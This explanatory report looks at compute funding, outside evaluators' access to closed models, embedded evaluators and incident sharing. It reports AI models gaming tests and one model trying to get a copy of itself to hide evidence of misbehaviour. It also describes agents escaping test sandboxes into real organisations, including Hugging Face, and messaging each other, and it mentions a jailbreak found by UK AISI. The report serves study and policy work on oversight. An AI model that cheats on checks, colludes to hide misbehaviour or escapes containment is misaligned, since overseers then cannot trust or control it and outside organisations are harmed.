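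The same machine also serves industrial policy. Start-ups that the Sovereign AI Unit backs can receive up to a million processor hours on it, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. An award of that size could run 1,000 processors for about six weeks. CSET counted about 3.3 million hours for all of the NAIRR pilot's AI projects. The two kinds of hour are not strictly comparable, but a few start-ups could use a good deal of the machine time that safety researchers also want.

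### Grants with cloud credits

Grants can pay for people as well as computing power. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The project supports research on alignment and on controlling AI systems that do not behave as their developers intend. It therefore funds only safety and security work, unlike NAIRR and AIRR, which also support other research.

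According to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, Amazon Web Services provides the project's computing power. DIGIT reported that the project offered up to £5 million in cloud credits at launch, in addition to grants. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, and the AI Security Institute says the funders may consider larger ones. The institute's specialists can help grant holders shape their work, and private investors may fund projects with commercial potential.

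The project is international. In February 2026 Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, announced that two of its researchers were among four Canadians to win support. Their money comes through a programme backed by the Canadian government, so each country can pay its own researchers while the funders coordinate what they support. Many of the grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the project by its publications.

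Cloud credits let researchers rent processors to train open models and study their internals. The project's website now also offers credits for using closed models through their developers' services. Neither kind of credit gives researchers access to confidential weights.

### Credits from developers

A developer can also give credits for its own models directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken applications from outside researchers, and companies have given credits through larger schemes such as NAIRR and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Credits suit people who want to test a closed model, because they pay for use of the model itself. They also presumably cost the donor much less than their recorded value, since a developer records the gift at the price customers pay rather than the cost of running the model.

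The largest sums may go to work other than studying the models. British biosecurity work is to receive credits of up to £200 million, more than three times UK AISI's annual funding, but scientists could use them to design better defences against a pandemic without learning anything about the security of the models. A total for "credits to researchers" can therefore greatly overstate how much outside scrutiny a company is paying for.

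### Tests on the developer's machines

UK AISI and CAISI's 2025 tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards are the main public example of testing on the developer's machines. Testing there avoids moving an unreleased model somewhere less secure, and it has produced clear results, such as the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

Nobody has published the amount of compute that these tests used. The companies' accounts describe testers using the models but don't indicate that they could read or change the weights. A team that wanted to study the internals of a frontier model would need to run its own programs where the weights are held, with only approved results leaving the site. The developer would have to trust those programs, and the team would have to trust that the weights were the ones the company actually uses.

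### What a set of tests costs

A mathematics test from September 2026 gives unusually full figures for the cost of running closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, chose 68 conjectures that were unsolved at the time and had been posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

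The mathematics test uses a method close to that of a hacking test, although mathematics itself is not a security risk. An AI agent works alone for hours on a difficult task, and the testers count how often it succeeds.

| What the testers run | Cost |
|---|---|
| One model, one attempt at each problem | 68 × $300 = $20,400 at most |
| Five models, one attempt each | 5 × $20,400 = $102,000 at most |
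| All attempts with the best model, GPT-6 Astra | More than $220,000 |

In the single pass, Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more. The whole effort cost nearly eleven times as much as one pass at the limit.

CAISI's entire budget of $10 million a year would pay for about 45 campaigns of that size, at $220,000 each, leaving nothing for staff to design the tests or read the results. If each of the 40 or so evaluations it had completed by May 2026 had cost that much, the total would have been almost $9 million. Many evaluations are surely much cheaper than this one, but an agency with CAISI's budget still has to choose between testing a few models exhaustively and testing many models once.

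That choice affects what the agency finds. Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, and Astra solved two of them in only one of three attempts. If the problems had been computer networks to break into, a tester who could afford only a single pass would have reported breaking into two, while an attacker with more money would have broken into five.

Some attempts went over the $300 limit because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch measured its spending at the prices of an older model. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the failed attempts had used $545 to $572 each, which brought the cost of the one pass to more than $35,000. They corrected the score by counting only solutions that had cost $300 or less at the true prices. The correction is sensible, but a small organisation that had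 to pay the bill might have run out of money halfway through.

These figures are based on the prices a customer would pay. OpenAI must have provided some form of access to the pre-release model, since it was not yet on sale, and may have waived some or all of the charge.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI, which had a newer unreleased model and its own computers. Within two months, the developer had shown abilities that had not shown up in the outside test. A similar gap in security research would mean that outsiders were underestimating the danger.

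### When the company under study pays

Researchers who use a developer's computing credits depend on the company they are studying. Even without any threat from the company, they may avoid questions that would embarrass it, especially if they hope for more credits next year. The company can also influence the field by choosing which subjects its credits support, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they specified purposes for their NAIRR pledges.

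Epoch AI has had trouble over company funding before. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's earlier collection of mathematics problems, and Epoch disclosed this only to contributors who asked. The Decoder attributed the initial silence to a non-disclosure agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it without running an independent test on problems it was holding back.

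Epoch AI has since called its handling of the disclosure a mistake. It now promises to tell all contributors who is paying, name the funders when it releases a benchmark, keep ownership of its benchmarks, and offer AI companies equal access to them. These are good rules for donated compute too. A reader who knows a developer paid for a test of its own model can at least look more carefully at what the researchers left out.

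Disclosure doesn't solve every problem. A company that runs the tests on its own service can usually see the questions, so a private benchmark may not stay private. Epoch's newer test handles part of the problem well because its code is public and Lean checks each proof, so OpenAI's involvement could not have made a false proof valid. Few security tests have such clear answers. Who paid the experts matters more when they can reasonably disagree, for example about whether a model's advice on a pathogen would help someone.

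Cloud companies can also have conflicts of interest. Amazon, whose cloud business provides the Alignment Project's compute, is a major investor in Anthropic. This conflict is weaker than when a developer pays for a study of its own model, especially because UK AISI and its partners choose the projects. Grant holders who study Anthropic's models should probably still mention it.

### Whether US agencies may accept donated compute

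US agencies may accept donated compute if Congress has authorized it. Without that authorization, the Antideficiency Act generally bars them from accepting voluntary services, and budget law stops them from supplementing their funding with private gifts. These rules protect Congress's control over what agencies do, since an agency that could run on donations could continue work that Congress had refused to fund.

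CAISI appears to have two lawful ways to accept computing power from others. The Secretary of Commerce can accept gifts of property to help the work of the department, which includes CAISI. A federal laboratory can also accept property and services from a partner under a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research. Cloud credits are somewhere between property and a service, so a research agreement, which covers both, would be safer than a gift.

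Much of the compute that companies gave to NAIRR is less of a problem, because it goes to researchers and the agencies mainly arrange who gets it. But the pilot's rules also allowed federal agencies to apply. If CAISI used OpenAI's credits to test an OpenAI model, it could look compromised even if it acted legally. The same is true if a developer lets CAISI run an unreleased model for free, which is effectively a donation of compute. Paying the normal price would avoid that, but it would send public money to the company being tested.

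### Deadlines, queues and shared machines

Public computers let researchers work without relying on developers for computing power, but access can be slow. Under the NAIRR pilot's rules, reviewers decided by the end of the month on requests that arrived by the 15th, so a researcher who applied on the 16th could wait about six weeks. That wait is reasonable for a study of how models learn, but too long for someone who has just found a way around a new model's safeguards and wants to know which other models it works on.

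NAIRR awards lasted twelve months. AIRR's Gateway awards also have a time limit, and UKRI extends them only in exceptional circumstances. Deadlines stop people from holding computing time that others could use, but they suit security research poorly. A team may spend months getting permission to use a model or recruiting a specialist, leaving little of its award. It may also need to repeat an attack after the developer has fixed the flaw, by which time the award may have ended.

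Other rules exclude applicants by country. A British evaluator without a US institutional partner could not apply to the NAIRR pilot, and AIRR does not support work outside the UK. An American non-profit and a British university that want to study the same open model may therefore need separate awards, on different machines and with different deadlines.

Security is the most serious limit on shared machines. A public supercomputer lets many people from many institutions run their own programs, which is nearly the opposite of how anyone would guard a frontier model. A stolen password or a badly configured folder could expose anything a project stored there. This matters little for a model that is already public, but a developer would have good reason to keep confidential weights off such a machine.

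The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead NAIRR Secure, a branch of NAIRR that is exploring protected computing for sensitive data. Much of the help it gets from the companies concerns medical records. The same methods might one day protect model weights, but they would have to stop foreign intelligence services as well as ordinary breaches of privacy.

### Pooled funds and independent allocation

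A pooled fund can weaken the link between a donor and a particular study. Several companies pay into it, and people who work for none of them choose the projects. A researcher whose work embarrasses one company can still apply for funding the next year. NAIRR and the Alignment Project both work this way to some extent, although NAIRR let donors restrict what their credits could be used for.

Cash would work better than credits because researchers could spend it on whichever model they wanted to study. Companies may prefer to give credits because credits cost them less and can be spent only on their own models, so a fund that accepted only cash would probably be smaller. As a compromise, the fund could accept credits but let its reviewers decide how to use them, within broad limits such as "security research". It could also reserve some computing time for urgent work and decide on those requests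 within days.

The fund would still need protection against donors leaving. If one company supplied half of the money, the reviewers might hesitate to approve a project that could drive that company away. Multi-year commitments and public money alongside the companies' contributions would help.

Money alone would help much less with studying confidential weights. A fund could pay for a secure laboratory or for researchers to work at a developer's site, but the developer would still decide whether to give them access to the weights.

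## How do academic and independent researchers get access to closed models?

A developer that keeps its model's weights private decides who may study the model and how closely. Academic researchers usually start with the access any customer can buy. A few third-party evaluators get more access through individually negotiated agreements. Since October 2026, six METR staff have had roughly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessors.

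### What each level of access can show

Developers often promise "deep access", but the phrase has no settled meaning. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what researchers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine the first two into five rough levels.

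| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it newly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send requests to the public product | Will the product help a customer who makes a harmful request? |
| Queries without safeguards | Use a version that does not refuse, or switch off the filters | Could the model do the harmful task if its safeguards failed? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Could extra training bring out an ability that requests alone do not reveal? |
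| Reasoning traces and activations | Read the model's written working and the numbers inside it | Did the model fail because it could not do the task, or was it hiding its ability? |
| Training records and staff interviews | Read internal documents and question engineers | Did the training encourage this behaviour, and has the company seen it before? |

Researchers who use ordinary queries can test only what the company has already released, and usage limits can leave them with too few answers for reliable statistics. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher who is limited to 1,000 attempts has about a one in ten chance of seeing it.

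Testing a model without its safeguards shows whether it is unable to do a harmful task or only refuses to. OpenAI has let outside specialists in cybersecurity and biology test models with and without safeguards, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It also invited subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on a model that answers any request, and to judge how much it would help a novice. A university scientist can therefore get this access without belonging to an evaluation organisation, but needs an invitation.

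Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model learned during its original training but does not normally show. Academics can fine-tune some closed models as paying customers, but most cannot run the largest experiments. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. It asked outside assessors to review the methods because few organisations could repeat the work. The assessors persuaded OpenAI to change parts of the experiment, but they still had to rely on OpenAI's results.

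A model's written reasoning can reveal sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. But it may omit what drives the answer, so researchers also want the activations, the numbers inside a model as it works. They can search these for patterns that accompany lying, for example. Charnock and colleagues group written reasoning with ordinary answers, because both are text the model produces, and put activations in a deeper level of access. That level also includes the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, which can help a tester estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear.

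To answer some questions, researchers need information about the company as well as the model. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Training records can show whether a model received rewards for deceptive behaviour, which researchers could otherwise only guess from the finished model.

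Deep access in one area does not make up for shallow access in another. According to Charnock and colleagues, even evaluators who have all the training data can find it very hard to detect a backdoor through queries. Likewise, a thousand pages of internal documents are little use to someone who has only a week to test the model.

### Selection, payment and time

Developers choose their evaluators. Experts see this as a threat to independence, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, although developers have only a few organisations to choose from that can do the work.

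OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. METR declines payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and model use from companies, according to its *Featured Research*. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, not far below UK AISI's annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years. Few university groups have enough other funding to refuse a developer's money.

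Outside evaluators often lack time more than money. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Developers object that longer periods delay releases. They also keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so evaluators who start a month earlier may test a noticeably different version.

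UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert red-teaming, and OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI said other outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked, but the institute's team had found the weakness and probably knew best where to look.

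### Confidentiality and publication

Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI has published extracts from its own. The agreement's terms and everything an unreleased model produces are confidential. Evaluators may use their work in non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Another extract allows researchers to publish results from an already public version. Under such terms, an evaluator who found a serious danger shortly before a launch could warn OpenAI but would need its permission to warn anyone else.

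Companies have good reason to want some protection, since attackers can target evaluators too. METR (2026) tests its security at least once a year, regularly reviews who has access to what, and escalates security alerts that nobody has resolved within 12 hours. Attackers still stole a key METR used for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

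### One evaluation and its limits

METR (2026) is unusually clear about what it could and could not check when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI provided the final model, its unedited reasoning, and a "railfree" version that apparently had fewer restrictions. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR does not list access to fine-tuning, activations or training records.

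METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
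|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tests are reliable |

METR considered none of these figures robust but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied partly on the general trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores from OpenAI, so its outside assessment depended in part on the company's own evidence where METR's tests were weakest.

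OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents. A later model with fewer known incidents might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection. METR said testing of this kind could not rule that out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

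OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account. By informal agreement they checked it only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Few published evaluations include such a warning, and it is probably the most useful sentence in the account for readers deciding how far to trust it.

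### Tests that reached outside systems

Outside testing can do harm if a model escapes the test environment. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The test environments were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The problem was evidently not limited to one developer or one careless contractor. Models also reached outside systems in tests that the contractor Irregular ran for Meta and Google, and an incident at UK AISI in July involved 122 test runs.

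A realistic hacking test needs a capable model, often with its safeguards reduced, and a set of artificial targets. When an outsider runs the test, the developer usually supplies the model and the tester may supply the targets. Someone has to check that the test environment is closed, monitor the model during the test, and stop it if it gets out. If the two sides haven't agreed who does this, each can assume the other will. Neither can easily do it all alone, because the developer knows more about what the model might attempt and the tester knows more about how the environment connects to the outside world.

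They also can't rely on the model to detect the mistake. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety") links to a report that Claude mistook the outside systems for part of a simulation. A model instructed to attack an artificial network may also attack a real one.

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests after the incidents. On 31 August it announced that the tests had resumed with stronger isolation, live monitoring and stricter requirements for outside testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). METR, which had already examined the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, began investigating Anthropic's incidents.

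A small university group may struggle to meet the new controls' stricter requirements, which would leave more of the work to a few well-funded organisations. Live monitoring could also let a developer see which weaknesses the testers are pursuing. That is acceptable when the testers are helping the developer make repairs, but awkward when they are checking whether the developer is telling the truth.

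### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company and have continuing access to its systems and staff. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the pledge and give evaluators "employee-like access".

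Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

#### Anthropic and METR

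Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, but not about customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

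Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. These terms are considerably better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a company that uses a confidentiality claim to hide an embarrassing finding now risks a public complaint.

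The agreement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that also works with CAISI, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

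Anthropic had named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess, but Accenture does. It may still do careful technical work, but it would risk more revenue than METR by writing a harsh report.

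#### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said they would help it meet its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The AI blogger thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|
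| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; two public reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training through rewards) | METR sets priorities within the agreed scope; the scope of a second assessment is unsettled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
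| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes findings |

Some of this work could be valuable. Apollo will test specific claims, which are easier to refute than a general assurance that a model is safe. Two examples are that training did not encourage models to undermine their developer and that no model has tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using it. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

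Evaluators still have much less access than employees. They cannot access OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If someone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

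The confirmation rule protects readers from office rumours, and Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But an employee who wants to report a problem quietly may not come forward if the company has to know about the conversation. In October, OpenAI also dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

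OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Short pilots are a reasonable way to start, especially for a company that worries about leaks. But they do not fulfil Altman's promise, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

By December the programmes had produced little public evidence about embedded evaluation itself. METR had published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would run into 2027.

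### Dependence on the developer's goodwill

Outside evaluators have already found vulnerabilities that companies missed. A METR employee found several during three weeks of attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, later did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Evaluators can also get a company to reconsider its written claims. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, along with a list of the differences.

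Developers can restrict evaluators' access or choose not to work with them, and this can influence a report even if nobody censors it. METR ran a pilot risk assessment of several companies in early 2026, and says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. According to a reader's comment under the report, a footnote says that companies could leave silently at any time and that METR held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

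Many readers would want a study of several companies to compare them, but comparisons might have driven away the company that came out worst, leaving the public with less information than before. An evaluator in this position can leave out something important even if everything it reports is honest.

Editing can have a similar effect. RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face breach, although the researchers maintained that their main conclusions were unchanged. Such changes can still matter because people who skim a report often learn more from its emphasis than from its detailed findings.

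### Proposed remedies and the companies' objections

More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by companies. Legal protection for researchers who have no agreement with a developer is a separate problem.

#### Minimum standards for access

Charnock and colleagues propose matching the level of access to the stakes. Queries and basic information might be enough for a minor update. A model with significantly greater abilities would call for fine-tuning, some view of its internals and substantial documentation. Full access to the internals would be appropriate when a model's abilities have increased sharply or the decision to release it depends on the evaluation. They believe these levels fit the European code's requirement for "appropriate" access, but the code does not define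 the levels.

METR published its own proposals on 14 October, calling for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Ideally, evaluators could also use a company's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying the same question would, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Disclosing limits on access would be the easiest of these to adopt because it reveals no trade secrets. It would also let readers distinguish an evaluation based on a week of queries from one based on four months inside the company.

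Companies' main objection to deep access is that evaluators could take valuable knowledge to a rival, perhaps without meaning to. A skilled evaluator can work out some details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. A version without safeguards could also help a dishonest evaluator carry out an attack. Some information about risk is also commercially valuable, so no simple rule can separate the two.

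Developers can reduce the danger with ordinary security measures. They can keep the model on their own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts, record what evaluators open, and let them read the most sensitive documents only on site. CSET argues that recent privacy technology allows outside scrutiny without exposing intellectual property. Charnock and colleagues are more cautious because some of these tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large models. On-site work is therefore more practical for now, although it takes up staff time.

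Two other measures under discussion could weaken the evaluations. Companies might have employees watch embedded teams work, which would discourage frank conversations with staff. They might also bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This is a sensible precaution for individual evaluators, but it would be damaging if applied to whole organisations, because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and few others could take its place.

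#### Money and selection

Evaluators that refuse developers' money need another source of funding. A pooled fund that could pay for computing power could also pay evaluators' salaries. A developer could still refuse further access to an evaluator that criticized it, so the fund would work best if companies agreed to a minimum period of access when they joined.

Independent selection would address that weakness more directly. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The two are similar in the access they give, but a bank does not choose its examiner or decide when the examiner leaves. A panel without ties to the developers could assign evaluators from a list of qualified organisations, and each company could object on specific grounds, such as a conflict of interest or poor security.

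Because so few organisations are qualified, the panel would often have only two or three to choose from. It would probably have to help new evaluators gain experience before it could offer companies a real alternative to METR. They could gain that experience in Anthropic's lowest tier, if evaluators who do well there can move up even after publishing something the company dislikes.

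## How do the parties share news of threats and incidents, and what do they hold back?

Evaluators who work inside one company learn little about attacks on its rivals, so developers need other ways to share warnings. They exchange some privately through the Frontier Model Forum. Since July 2026, a US government clearinghouse called Gold Eagle has also collected reports of software flaws found with AI. Neither gives a developer an obvious way to tell an organisation that the developer's AI model has broken into its computers. OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers at least twice in 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, heard from OpenAI nine days after the agents got in, and the Australian government learned of the other break-in after twelve weeks.

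### Five kinds of news

The right recipient and the right speed depend on what has happened. The times below are rough.

| Kind of news | Example | Who needs it first | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of an attack | An internet address that an intruder is using | Security teams at other likely targets | Hours |
| Software vulnerability | A flaw that lets outsiders run commands on a server | The software's maker, then its users once a fix exists | Days |
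| Weakness in safeguards | A jailbreak that gets weapons advice from a model | The model's developer, then other developers | Days |
| Dangerous capability | An unreleased model can break into company networks | Agencies and defenders who must prepare | Weeks or months before release |
| Incident caused by a model | An agent escapes a test and enters someone else's systems | The owner of those systems | At once |

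A single mailing list would not work well for warnings about both intruders' internet addresses and software flaws. An intruder can change address in minutes, so a company should share the address quickly and widely. A software flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix, and a warning that spreads too widely before then will also reach attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. An incident report is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, within a set time after the event. Incident response means containing the damage during the incident, and it involves the affected parties as well as the company's staff. A developer can share information about jailbreaks freely and still be slow to contact the owner of a computer that its model has entered.

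### The developers' private exchange

In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists them as weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

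In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum had also used these exchanges to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gave neither the number of reports shared nor an example of a company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. The reported sharing is plausible, since a company that has already fixed its own model risks little by describing the jailbreak to a rival. Sharing news of a dangerous capability is riskier, because it can reveal how far ahead the company is.

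The exchange was still running in June 2026, when the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), described it in testimony for a congressional hearing. Its main weakness is that the 2025 agreement covers only Forum members, although the Forum's founding mandate was to create channels among companies, governments and others. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. For now, developers can brief agencies informally, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants clearer protections for companies that share information.

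### CISA's collaborative and the proposed centre

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA announced in 2021, connects federal agencies with companies that choose to take part. A company can send it unclassified reports of cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. CISA analyses the reports, removes identifying details and passes the results to other industry partners.

In January 2025 the collaborative published a playbook on how companies should share this information when AI systems are involved. The playbook covers incidents and vulnerabilities, and Mitch and colleagues suggest extending it to signs of compromise, such as an attacker's internet addresses. The AI industry has taken part in the collaborative's exercises, but it is unclear whether anyone has used the playbook in a real incident.

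Companies may not turn first to a government sharing programme. People RAND interviewed complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that there were too many agencies to deal with. RAND also cites a 2019 survey of technology staff whose organisations used threat intelligence, in which only 15 to 18% named a government sharing programme as their main source.

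The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a separate AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), but it is unclear whether it has opened or who would belong to it. Several industries have such centres, through which competing companies exchange threat reports and advice. Frontier developers had none of their own when Mitch and colleagues at RAND wrote their 2025 report. The RAND team suggested a special interest group inside the information technology industry's existing centre, and a companion body for suppliers such as hardware makers. They would want developers to show that they need a separate centre before one is created, which is sensible because the largest developers already have the Forum.

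### Gold Eagle

The executive order of June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with CISA, the NSA and volunteers from industry. The White House (2026) launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle. It is meant to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which matter most and help distribute the fixes.

AI has made this work more urgent. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI-generated bug reports have overwhelmed these volunteers, who can't ignore them because some are startlingly accurate.

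CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages the clearinghouse and that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, will search for flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) expected Anthropic to join and said the White House did not name the open-source groups and infrastructure companies taking part. Nobody has to participate or report anything.

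Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts for CISA. In August CISA added a Gold Eagle tool that takes in AI-generated reports in bulk, checks them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Otherwise, if ten companies ran the same model on the same program, the program's maintainers might get ten reports of one flaw. A report that passes the checks opens a case in VINCE, where CISA, the software's maker and the person who found the flaw can work on it together.

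The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but it is unclear how many it has helped to fix. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises overblown but expected some help with deciding what to repair first. That seems fair, because someone still has to write and install the repairs after the reports are sorted. After hackers exploited Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, in 2021, government and industry needed months to find and fix the affected software, even though the flaw was widely known.

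The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that companies should keep reporting active incidents through existing channels rather than through Gold Eagle.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code, or "flag". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software through a service called Artifactory. They found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet, and they used it to leave messages for one another.

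The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; an OpenAI team notices unauthorised internet access and messages between agents |
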